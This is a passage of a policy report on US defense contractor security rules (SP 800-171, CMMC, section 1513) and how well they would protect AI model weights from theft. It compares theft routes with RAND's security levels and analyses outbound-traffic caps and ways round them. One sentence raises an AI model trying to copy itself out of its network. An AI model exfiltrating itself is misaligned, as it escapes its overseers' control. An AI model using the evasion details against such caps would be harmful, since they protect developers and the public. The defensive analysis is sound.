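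### The theft of 614 gigabytes

The Sea Dragon theft is a useful test of the American requirements because the attackers worked for a foreign state and took the kind of material the requirements exist to protect. The break-ins took place in January and February 2018, after the deadline for meeting SP 800-171 had passed at the end of December. The contractor should therefore already have had all 110 protections, or at least a written plan for installing the missing ones.

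Officials have never disclosed how the attackers got in, so nobody outside the investigation can say which protection failed. One can still go through the steps necessary for any such theft and see which requirements apply.

Multifactor authentication would keep out an attacker who had only stolen or guessed a password. Prompt patching would close known vulnerabilities in internet-facing equipment. The inspector general found both missing at most of the firms it tested a few months later.

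SP 800-171 requires a firm to limit each user's access to what they need for their job. An engineer who works on sensor housings does not need access to the Navy's electronic warfare library. If the contractor had enforced such limits, an intruder using that engineer's account would have found much less.

Encrypting stored files helps if somebody steals a disk. It does little against an intruder who has taken over a legitimate account, because the system decrypts the files for that user.

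The contractor probably had its best chance to detect the theft while the attacker was copying the files out. Spread evenly over two months, 614 gigabytes is about 10 gigabytes a day. SP 800-171 requires firms to monitor outgoing traffic, and somebody who knew what normal traffic looked like might have noticed. This would be much harder at a firm that regularly sends large sensor recordings to its customers, and a patient attacker would copy files during office hours to blend in.

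The DoD's scoring fits this theft fairly well. It deducts five times as many points for unmonitored traffic as for unprotected stored files, and in this case monitoring would very likely have mattered more than protecting the files.

But none of the 110 requirements limits how much CUI a firm may store on one network, even though the amount stolen made this theft so serious. A contractor with a perfect score could have held the same 614 gigabytes, and an intruder who got past its defenses could have taken all of it. The Navy could have reduced the loss by sending the contractor fewer files or requiring it to delete old ones, but assessors don't check for either.

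Level 2 was also not meant to be enough against state-backed attackers. Level 3 requires round-the-clock monitoring and active searches for intruders, which would have improved the contractor's chances of interrupting the theft during the two months the intruder went unnoticed.

### What the DoD measures

The defense policy law for fiscal year 2020 required the DoD to develop quantitative measures of how much its contractor security framework reduced the loss of CUI. In December 2021 GAO found that the DoD had no such measures for CMMC. The DoD was counting trained assessors and accredited firms, which measures the program's growth but not what it has prevented. GAO suggested counting how often attackers copied DoD data out of contractors' networks. DoD officials told GAO that they had been focusing on starting the pilot.

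In March 2023 the CMMC office wrote a plan for measuring results, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The plan calls for matching anonymized assessment results to the individual NIST requirements, to help judge how effective each requirement is. Assessment results alone are not enough for that. If a third of firms failed the requirement to monitor traffic, for example, the DoD would still need to know whether those firms lose more data. It could find out by linking the results to the incident reports that contractors must file under clause 7012, but no analysis of this kind is public.

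Incident reports are also an unreliable measure of protection. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 incidents to the DoD Cyber Crime Center, a tiny number for an industry of some 200,000 companies. The reports covered stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as break-ins. In 84 cases the contractor could not determine whether private personal information was involved. A firm that keeps no logs may never detect a theft, so a certified firm that monitors its network may report more thefts than an uncertified one while suffering fewer.

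A simple comparison of certified and uncertified contractors would therefore mislead in several directions at once:

- Careful firms certify first, which makes certification look more effective than it is.
- Certified firms detect more, which makes it look less effective.
- The DoD requires certificates for its more sensitive work, and spies prefer to attack firms that do it, which also makes certification look less effective.

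Nobody knows how large these effects are, so nobody can correct for them.

### Studies that could settle it

DIBCAC could cheaply measure the accuracy of self-assessments by drawing contractors at random from the DoD's database, inspecting them at short notice, and publishing how far the reported scores differ from the measured ones, without naming anyone. A sample of 100 firms would give the share of badly wrong scores to within about ten percentage points. The inspector general's experience suggests starting with a longer list, since only nine of its 26 contractors were suitable. At that rate, DIBCAC would need about 290 names. It assessed only about 70 entities a year in its first five years, and at that pace 100 inspections would take more than a year.

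The same method would work for private assessors. If DIBCAC reinspected a random sample of firms within a few weeks of their certification, the DoD would learn how often these assessors pass networks that they should fail.

Measuring thefts is harder. The best study design would use a lottery. The DoD could randomly divide contractors with similar work into two groups, require outside assessments of one group immediately, and let the other continue with self-assessment for three years. Random assignment would spread careful and careless owners evenly across both groups. The phased schedule that the DoD suspended in July 2026 would have suited this study, because many firms were going to wait until 2028 anyway. A narrower restart would offer another opportunity.

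The lottery could show whether the audit adds protection, but not whether the 110 requirements do, because both groups would have to meet them. The DoD could not reasonably exempt firms from protecting its drawings just for an experiment.

The main obstacle to measuring whether certification protects firms is the small number of certified firms. Suppose that one firm in a hundred suffers a detected theft within three years and that an outside assessment halves the risk. To have an 80% chance of seeing the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 4,700 firms with an outside assessment and as many without one. By August 2026, private assessors had certified fewer than half of the 4,700 needed.

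A study using simulated attacks would need far fewer firms. If hired testers could steal a dummy drawing from 60% of the self-assessed firms but only 40% of the audited ones, fewer than 100 firms in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The Cyber AB has asked the DoD to include such tests in CMMC and to subsidize them, because small contractors tend to skip them because of the cost. A tester on a two-week contract can do less than an intelligence service with two years, so the results would apply more to ordinary intruders than to the people who stole from the Navy's contractor. The study would still provide the first direct evidence of whether audited networks are harder to steal from.

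The researchers would also need a way to find thefts that the victims missed. The National Security Agency already offers defense contractors free threat information and vulnerability checks, and about 1,600 firms and other participants were using its services in August 2025, according to GAO. If the agency monitored both groups in the same way, certified firms would no longer appear to suffer more thefts just because they search for them more thoroughly.

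## Would these controls stop the theft of an AI model's weights?

The US requirements for defense contractors would stop some thieves from copying an AI model's weights, but probably not a foreign intelligence service that made the theft a priority. SP 800-171 and its stricter supplement, SP 800-172, address most ways into a network. But none of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 limits how much data may leave the network. Such a limit protects weights unusually well because the files are so large.

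### Where the weights are

Developers train large models on thousands of specialized chips called accelerators. A model of a terabyte or more doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share of the weights in its memory, and the chips exchange data continuously while training adjusts the weights. The cluster periodically saves a full copy of the model to storage so a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work.

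After training, the developer loads copies of the weights onto the servers that answer users. The chips that produce an answer must together hold all the weights, and a popular service runs many such groups of chips, often in several data centers. Researchers also need access to the weights to train the model further, test it and study how it works inside. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, lists five environments that a developer has to protect: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the public service, and installations where another organization runs the model on its own premises.

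In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit AI security project, said that AI developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops. The speaker expected them to confine the weights to data centers over time.

A machine shop can reduce the number of computers it has to secure by moving its drawings to a few isolated ones. An AI developer can do the same with the weights of a retired model, but not with those of a model that is serving millions of users.

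Encrypting the stored files also offers only limited protection, because the chips need the actual numbers to calculate with, so the weights are readable in memory whenever the model runs. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that the next step should be confidential computing, in which a sealed part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technique not yet ready for production use on AI chips. The Task Force's draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still found gaps. For example, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers' commercial security claims exclude physical attacks.

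Model weights have leaked before. RAND cites press reports of leaks involving a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024, and considers at least one of these leaks the permanent loss of a model that was then among the best.

### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of weight security now use the scale of security levels (SLs) from RAND's report. RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies. They compiled 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, from exploiting software flaws to bribing employees. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method is for each class against a technology company with ordinary protections. Each SL is the protection a developer needs against one class of attacker.

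| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what RAND includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests, staff on call around the clock |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders | SP 800-171, CMMC Level 3, a program against insider threats |
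| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | FedRAMP High controls, isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equal to that of the most sensitive classified material |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 developer must also meet the requirements of the three lower levels. SL3 requires two independent layers of defense, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer counts as independent if it should still hold after every other layer has failed.

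The CMMC program reaches about the middle of RAND's scale. The DoD wrote the Level 3 requirements with state-backed attackers in mind, but RAND expected those requirements to be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state. RAND made that forecast before the DoD settled the final list of 24 requirements, but the final list includes neither the isolated storage nor the hardware limits that RAND prescribes for SL4. Most of the contractors in the 2019 DoD audit did not consistently use multifactor authentication, which is part of SL1, the lowest level.

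RAND describes the levels as a rough guide, not a compliance standard. The list of attack routes is better supported than the lists of protections. The researchers generally looked for evidence that somebody had used each route, although for some they relied on experts' judgment, while the lists of protections rest mostly on opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 would already stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nobody has published a test of a developer's network that would settle the disagreement.

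### Work on the higher levels since 2024

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and hopes developers could then switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip suppliers. The draft standard acknowledges help from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but says this does not imply endorsement.

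Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years, and a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, they propose a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the few systems that must read them, such as those that train and run the model. Each enclave stays within one building and may run only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Experiments that do not need the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network.

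The draft concentrates on things that take years to obtain, such as suitable buildings and chips with the right security features. Its main use case is a developer that is close to automating its own AI research and gets more and more of its model's value from internal use. Isolation is more realistic for such a developer than for a company whose income depends on a public service. But it has considerable drawbacks. Enclaves in different cities could exchange large files only by having someone carry encrypted disks between them, which might rule out training one model across several sites. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

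RAND's lead author has called for the government to speed this up. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program and warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If that happens, RAND's classes of attacker will become outdated, because a criminal group might soon be able to carry out operations that only a state could in 2024.

It is hard to say which level the leading developers have reached. The Task Force's co-leader noted in 2025 that no company had stated its level publicly and could offer only a personal estimate. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that extends the framework from weights to research methods, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, which match industry best practice.

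In May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, activated the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a tier in its own policy for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. It described more than 100 security controls, which its longer report says are meant to protect weights against non-state attackers. That aim resembles RAND's SL3, but the two scales are separate and the shared number does not make the levels equivalent. By its own description, Anthropic was not promising in 2025 to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

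### Matching the controls to the routes of theft

The table below compares six broad routes of theft with the protection a developer would have if it applied both NIST standards to every system that holds its weights, whether or not a contract required it. The SP 800-172 column follows the September 2025 draft of the third revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025). NIST published the final text under the same title in May 2026 (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026), so details may differ. CMMC still uses the 2021 edition, but *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, advises firms to plan for the new one before the DoD adopts it.

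| Route | SP 800-171 requires | SP 800-172 adds | Missing for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Multifactor authentication, limits on failed logins, access only to what a job needs | Monitoring of accounts for unusual use, verification of devices | Interfaces that let people use the model without reading its weights |
| Software flaws | Scans, timely repairs, protection against malicious code | Searches for hidden intruders, penetration tests, isolation of components | Defenses that hold against flaws nobody has reported, accelerators that run only signed code |
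| Insiders | Screening, separation of duties, training on warning signs | Approval by two people, behavior analysis, access agreements | A strict limit on how many people can reach the weights |
| Suppliers | Control of connections to outside systems | Integrity checks on software and firmware, training on counterfeit parts | Audits of chips and of the open-source software that runs models |
| Physical access | Locks, visitor escorts, entry logs, control of portable storage | Alarms, surveillance, control of equipment going in and out | Tamper-resistant accelerators, shielding against electronic eavesdropping |
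| Bulk copying | Monitoring of traffic, no connections without approval | Separate networks, controlled transfers between them | A cap on how much data may leave |

Attackers can choose among these routes, so strong protection on one does not make up for weak protection on another. RAND gives the example of a developer with thorough security that has left a second, less protected copy of the weights somewhere. A developer with an SPRS score of 109 could have its single failure on the route the thief takes.

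SP 800-171 works best against stolen passwords and known software flaws, the routes that ordinary criminals use most. It requires timely repairs but doesn't define "timely", whereas RAND suggests that an SL3 developer install critical updates within two days on employees' devices and seven on production systems. States can also use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and no repair schedule helps with those. For these, RAND recommends the independent layers and a drastic reduction in the amount of software that can access the weights.

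Weights can be protected against stolen credentials in a way that drawings cannot. An engineer has to see a drawing to make the part, so a thief with the engineer's account can see it too. But a developer can let employees use a model without access to its weights, through an interface that accepts questions and returns answers. RAND recommends this from SL3 upward, even for trusted researchers. It warns that a poorly designed interface may still leak the weights gradually, and that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and studying models, provide full access. SP 800-171's rule that users should have only the access their jobs require also favors such an interface. An assessor could still accept a researcher's full access as necessary, because many people in the field work that way.

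At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Some of its experts thought the total had to fall to the low tens, while others considered such cuts unnecessary or unworkable. Neither NIST standard sets such limits. SP 800-172 requires two people to approve sensitive actions, but the DoD left this rule out of the 24 requirements it chose for CMMC Level 3. Anthropic lists two-party authorization among its ASL-3 measures, so on this point its published practice goes further than the DoD's strictest certificate.

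Thiergart and colleagues also consider an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the network, an insider threat that no defense standard had to address. They expect most defenses against spies to work against such a model too, and leave specific measures to later versions.

The 110 requirements are weakest against attacks through suppliers, because Revision 2 has no family of requirements for supply chain risk. An AI developer depends on a few chip makers, on cloud companies that may own the buildings where the weights are stored, and on a great deal of open-source software. RAND doubts that popular machine learning software would pass the strict review it prescribes for SL4, because each program relies on so many others. A developer would have to invest heavily in securing that software or build its own.

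Physical protection has a similar gap. A locked server room with a visitor log suits a forty-person machine shop, but at SL3 RAND calls for at least two locked or guarded checkpoints between any public area and the machines, hourly sweeps for intruders and monthly sweeps for unauthorized devices. From SL4, it is also concerned about equipment that gives off signals an eavesdropper could pick up.

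The defense standards do not address one category of attack. Without breaking in, an outsider can ask a public AI service a very large number of questions and use the answers to train an imitation, or try to work out parts of the model itself. NIST had no reason to write a requirement for this, because a contractor has no reason to open its drawings to questions from the public. RAND suggests watching for unusual patterns of questions and limiting how many one account can ask. Most of its experts agreed that nobody really knows how feasible such attacks are.

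### How long does it take to copy a model?

The time needed to copy a file over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Sizes are usually in bytes and speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so the formula is

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second.

A one-terabyte file has 8 × 10¹² bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second. A large data center's connection may run at 100 gigabits per second, which would move the same file in 80 seconds.

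| What the thief copies | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawing (5 megabytes) | 0.4 seconds | 4 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Weights, 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| Weights, 10 terabytes | 9.3 days | 93 days | 2.5 years |

A cap on outgoing traffic gives a developer more time to detect the theft of its weights. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte takes about nine days, so monitoring staff who usually notice an intruder within a week would probably catch the thief before the copy was complete. Without a cap, the copy could be finished before anyone looked at the first alarm.

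A cap on outbound data would do very little to protect the machine shop. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could take fifteen drawings a minute, each of them useful by itself. The 614 gigabytes stolen from the Navy's contractor would have taken less than six days to copy at that speed, and the thieves had two months. The shop could not set the cap much lower, because it sends drawings to customers and suppliers every day, and a limit tight enough to stop a theft would also stop its business. Model weights, by contrast, rarely need to leave the developer's systems. A partial copy of them is also worth much less, since a thief with a random tenth of the numbers usually cannot run the model.

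The calculation overstates how long a theft would take. Developers often store each weight with 16 bits of precision, but a copy with only 4 bits per weight still performs decently. That shrinks a one-terabyte model to 250 gigabytes, the size in the second row of the table. Many models also use only some of their specialized parts for each question, so RAND considers it possible that a quarter of the weights would be enough to give a thief dangerous abilities. It advises developers to assume that a thief needs to copy at most a tenth of the model's size on disk. For a one-terabyte model that is 100 gigabytes, which takes 22 hours at 10 megabits per second instead of nine days.

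The cap must also apply to the combined traffic of all outbound connections. Twenty connections limited to 10 megabits per second each add up to 200, and a thief who used all of them could copy a full terabyte in about 11 hours. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, which is one reason physical security matters even though most thieves would steal the weights remotely.

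### Do the defense standards set a cap?

None of the 110 requirements in NIST 800-171 caps how much data may leave a network. The closest are two requirements on network boundaries. Requirement 3.13.6, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, tells a firm to deny all network traffic by default and allow only exceptions. NIST's discussion says that only essential and approved connections should be allowed, whether inbound or outbound, but the requirement doesn't limit how much data may pass over them. If a developer approves a link between its storage and a partner's data center, a thief who gains control of that link could send the entire model over it without breaking the rule. Requirement 3.13.1 obliges firms to "monitor, control, and protect" communications at their boundaries, according to STIG Viewer. A developer could satisfy this with a cap, but also with a firewall and someone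 who reads its logs.

The 2021 edition of SP 800-172, on which CMMC Level 3 is based, comes a little nearer to a cap on outgoing data. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.3e*, a compliance reference page, gives the wording of a requirement to control the flow of information between security domains, which are parts of a network with different levels of protection. Its companion page, *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.4e*, covers physical or logical isolation. A developer would install a cap at the one controlled exit of an isolated network, but neither requirement mentions a quantity. In the draft of the third revision, Ross and Pillitteri list 16 requirements for system and communications protection, including decoys, separate subnetworks and limits on device ports. None of the requirements' titles refers to the volume of outgoing data.

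SP 800-53, the larger catalog from which NIST derives both standards, has a more promising control. SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", requires an organization to prevent information from leaving and to test regularly whether it can get out. Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)* lists it in the FedRAMP High baseline, which RAND includes in SL4. SP 800-171 requires no such test, but the British standard requires a yearly one from Level 2 upward.

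Even SC-7(10) does not by itself cap outbound bandwidth. Thiergart and colleagues adapted it in their draft, which has organizations physically limit the bandwidth out of each weight enclave. The limit must be low enough, given the model's size, that copying the weights would take an impractical amount of time. They chose a hardware limit because it keeps working even if an intruder has taken over the software unnoticed.

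NIST or the DoD could easily close this gap in the written requirements by adding a sentence about systems that hold very large, valuable files. The sentence would be pointless for most contractors, which is probably why nobody has written it.

### Caps in practice

Anthropic is the clearest published example of a developer using caps. In May 2025, it explained that limiting the rate of outbound traffic helps protect a model's weights because they are so large. An attempt to copy them should cause unusual bandwidth use, which security systems can detect and block. To set the limits, Anthropic's staff also had to work out how data left the company's systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to other problems.

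The company expected that, over time, it would become very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It did not claim that the limits were already tight enough for this. In May 2025, they supported detection but could not yet prevent theft on their own.

For SL4, RAND suggests that all the data leaving a protected installation in a year should total no more than about 5% of the size of the weights, though it wants more research on the threshold. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second on average, which is slower than an old dial-up modem. At that rate, copying the whole model would take twenty years, and copying the tenth of it that RAND treats as the cautious minimum would take two.

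A public service could hardly operate within this limit. At about six bytes per English word, 13 kilobits per second is roughly 260 words a second for all of an installation's users. A service that sends out a million words a second would use up the yearly allowance of 50 gigabytes in a little over two hours and send out a terabyte of legitimate text every two days. A thief might hide stolen weights in that text, though the developer could look for output that does not read like language. The developer could also divide the service into many installations, each with its own allowance, but a thief who controlled several could collect a different piece of the weights from each.

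This probably explains much of the "heated debate" that RAND reports among its experts. Some thought that limits on output were incredibly useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmed legitimate work. Both views can be right about different systems. Training clusters and storage send out little text, so a developer can cap their output tightly. For the public service, RAND hopes for hardware that holds the weights and is physically unable to release anything except answers to questions. In 2024 it recommended developing such devices, because they did not exist for AI models.

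Research systems are in between. For SL3, RAND suggests letting up to 50 researchers run any code on the weights, with each allowed to take out at most one gigabyte a month. A researcher who used the full quota to steal would get 12 gigabytes a year, about 1.2% of a one-terabyte model. An attacker in control of all 50 accounts would get 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, far above the 1% a year that RAND gives as an example of a safe total. The quotas therefore protect against a single corrupt employee, but protecting against an intruder who has taken over the whole research network would also require an overall cap.

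At SL5, RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network by any means. At that rate, a thief would need 20 months to take a terabyte, but only two months to take a tenth of that, the cautious estimate. RAND also requires several people to review and approve each transfer.

The Task Force's draft suggests ways to do useful work within such limits. A developer can process results inside the enclave and send out only summaries, or remove the long intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. It can also have the protected model plan an experiment and let a less capable model outside the enclave carry it out.

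Caps on outgoing data depend on weights staying much larger than the outputs that people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it fails. RAND warns that caps may become unworkable if much smaller models become dangerous enough to protect. A 10-gigabyte model would take just over two hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second.

Caps on traffic do not protect a developer's other secrets. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because a model's architecture, the design that exists before training starts, is far less information and many employees have to know it. According to RAND's later report on research methods, a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of these secrets. In this respect such secrets are more like the valve drawings than the weights, and SP 800-171's ordinary controls on who may see what, despite their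 gaps, matter more for them than any limit on traffic.

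## Can rules built for documents and buildings certify an AI developer?

A government that asks an AI developer to protect its model weights also needs a way to check that it does. The United States could extend two existing systems, CMMC and the National Industrial Security Program, which covers classified contracts and whose manual became a binding regulation, 32 CFR part 117, in 2021. Neither applies to the weights of an ordinary commercial model. Since December 2025 the law has required the DoD to build an AI security framework on top of CMMC, but no such framework is publicly known.

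### What the older rules assume

Suppose our forty-person machine shop had a facility clearance and one secret drawing of a valve. Under part 117, the drawing would have SECRET at the top and bottom of the page, so that anyone who picked it up would know how to treat it. The shop would name an employee as its facility security officer. It would keep the drawing in an approved safe or secured room, and somebody would check the locks at the end of each working day. If staff could not find the drawing within a reasonable time, they would have to presume it lost and report this to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which supervises cleared companies for the DoD.

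These rules suit an object that is marked, has a keeper and an assigned place, and will be noticed if it goes missing. Model weights fit this description poorly, though worse on some points than others.

When an engineer converts a labeled model to lower precision or trains it a little further, the result is a new file of weights with no label unless somebody adds one. Part 117 handles the same problem in documents by requiring anyone who copies or paraphrases classified text to carry the markings over. A similar rule for weights would have to define which models derived from the original must carry its label. A compressed copy obviously should. A small model that the developer trained on the large model's answers is a harder case, because it may have some of the same dangerous abilities but contain none of the original weights.

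Finding a custodian for model weights is also difficult. For top secret documents, control officials keep records of everyone who has had access. But software reads weights far more often than people do. Training jobs, backup programs and the servers that answer users all load them, usually through accounts that belong to no particular employee. A developer can still name the few people allowed to make copies, as RAND recommends. It would also have to decide who is responsible when an AI agent working under an engineer's login opens the files.

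The idea of an approved place applies better to an AI developer, which has a limited number of data centers where guards, alarms and visitor controls work well. Part 117 would probably protect them better than the locked server room that satisfies SP 800-171. But a safe protects a paper drawing because a thief has to carry it out, while most thieves would take model weights over the network. A cloud company may also own the building, and it would need its own approval.

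A thief can copy a model's weights and leave every file in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The assumption that somebody will notice a loss therefore fails for weights. Spies created the same problem before computers by photographing documents and putting them back. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, copied hundreds of thousands of files from classified networks, and investigators learned of it because an online acquaintance reported her. For weights, the closest equivalent to a missing document is a record of unusually heavy outgoing traffic.

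The rules about people carry over best to an AI developer. Part 117 requires background investigations, reports of suspicious contacts, a program against insider threats, and a review of foreign ownership. CMMC does much less to guard against an employee whom a foreign government has bribed or threatened. These rules would burden a developer heavily, though, because only US citizens can normally obtain a clearance and AI companies recruit researchers from all over the world, so some of the people who trained a model might lose access to it.

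### Classified computers

Defenders of the older rules can reply that these rules have long covered more than paper. Part 117 applies to contractors' computers, and a contractor may not process classified information on a system until the government has authorized that system.

The contractor appoints a security manager for the system and writes a plan describing the system's boundary. It selects controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalog and shows that they work. DCSA staff review the evidence, and a government official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The authorization covers only that system and normally lasts up to three years, during which the contractor must monitor the system and report significant changes. The process involves no score and no private assessor chosen by the contractor.

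Many of these systems have no connection to the internet. To move an unclassified file out, a trained employee checks it for hidden material, copies it to a disk and logs the transfer. Without help from an insider or a supplier, a thief would find it very hard to take a terabyte of data out of such a network.

Commercial AI models can run in these conditions. In May 2026 the DoD announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on its classified networks (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The users are cleared people doing government work. The arrangement may still be awkward for software sold as an online service, since the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal year 2027 defense policy bill calls for a study of how to offer such services on classified networks.

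A developer could also train models on an isolated network. The chips work just as well there, but staff would have to carry in training data and software updates, and researchers could not work from home. This would slow development, so a company racing its competitors would be reluctant to do it.

An AI developer cannot serve the public this way. The service in the previous section sends out a million words a second. To check that output as classified systems require, 240,000 people would have to be reading at any given moment, at 250 words a minute each. An automatic filter could replace them, but then the network would be connected to the internet and its security would depend on the filter.

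A developer could keep training and unreleased models on an isolated network and run its public service on a connected one. That would protect a new model during the months when rivals have nothing like it. To release the model, however, the developer has to copy its weights to the connected network, and the isolated network then no longer protects it. Likewise, an official could correctly certify that the copies on the DoD's classified networks are safe, but a thief could still steal the same weights from the public service.

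### Does the government have authority over the weights?

Both systems cover government information. Under the federal CUI regulation, information counts as CUI only if the government, or somebody acting for it, created or possesses it. The regulation expressly excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and did not get from an agency or create for one. If a company trains a model with its own money on its own data, the weights therefore contain no CUI, and CMMC does not apply to them, however dangerous the model is.

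Classification has a similar limit. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. They could not classify a commercial developer's model weights just because stealing them would harm the country.

If the DoD paid a developer to train a model further on controlled maintenance records, some of those records might be recoverable from the new weights, and the department could reasonably treat the weights as CUI. The 110 requirements would then apply to the new version but not to the original, which has nearly all the same abilities.

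Even a developer with a defense contract might not be subject to CMMC. The program exempts contracts solely for off-the-shelf products, and a company could argue that an unmodified public model is one. "Other transaction" agreements, such as OpenAI's $200 million prototype award of June 2025, also largely fall outside the ordinary purchasing regulations, including the DFARS, so an officer who wanted CMMC's terms in one would have to negotiate them.

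### Section 1513

Congress addressed this gap in section 1513 of the defense policy law for fiscal year 2026. The text, as AGORA reproduces it, covers any AI system that the DoD acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods. The requirements would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under a "contract or other agreement" with the department, so a prototype agreement like OpenAI's would count. They would apply even if the information is not CUI.

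The DoD must write a security framework that covers supply chains, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, among other things. As far as feasible, it must draw on NIST's SP 800 series and build the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC. The department must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework.

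The framework must also give priority to the most capable AI systems. For these, the strictest requirements must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", a legal category of government systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Congress thus asked for a framework that starts from CMMC but whose strictest requirements are close to the rules for classified computers, which require far more security than most contractors' networks have.

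Several parts of the text would make this hard to achieve for weights:

- The paragraph on insider threats names the workforce of the DoD, not that of the developer. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could add developers' employees.
- Any extra requirements for the top tier should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software, though they may have components specific to AI. A cap on outgoing data makes sense for weights and for little else.
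- Requirements must be narrowly tailored to the task a company performs, and the department must weigh their benefits against the cost of slowing AI development.

It is also unclear which copies of a model's weights the requirements would cover. Read literally, the definition includes every copy the developer keeps, because the weights are a component of the system the DoD bought. If the DoD were worried about cost, it could read the definition more narrowly and regulate only the copy that serves it, which would be much cheaper but would do almost nothing to prevent theft. Neither reading covers a model that the developer uses only internally.

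### The position in December 2026

The law sets no deadline for the framework itself and required only a status update to the congressional defense committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published after that date, treats the content of the framework as the open question. As of early December, no framework, draft DFARS clause or text of the update is publicly known. The department may have briefed Congress privately, as the law allows.

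CMMC is a discouraging precedent. As Crowell & Moring notes, it also began with a provision in a defense policy law, the one for fiscal year 2020. The contract rule took effect nearly six years after that law. At the same pace, contractors would first face the AI requirements in late 2031. The DoD would also be building on a program whose outside assessments it has suspended and whose rules it may rewrite.

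*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) contrasts the cost-benefit test in section 1513 with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June a presidential memorandum told the Defense Department to review its purchasing within 120 days so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress will have to press for a serious weighing of the risks.

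Neighboring provisions do not fill the gap. Section 1512 requires a security policy for the DoD's own AI systems, with a report due by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Under section 1533, a DoD team has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing the models the department uses. Assessments are mandatory only for systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, so they could miss a very powerful model that a few specialists use.

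Members of Congress have since proposed more specific duties. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would apply to companies with DoD agreements for AI worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, these companies would have to tell the department who can access their weights, report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and report serious flaws or worrying behavior in a model within seven days of determining that they are significant. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A House amendment from June, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would instead have the DoD issue voluntary guidance on insider threats. Another Senate bill, described by PYMNTS, would direct the National Security Agency to identify the weaknesses unique to protecting advanced AI. That work would help whoever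 has to write the framework, since NIST's standards were not designed to protect weights.

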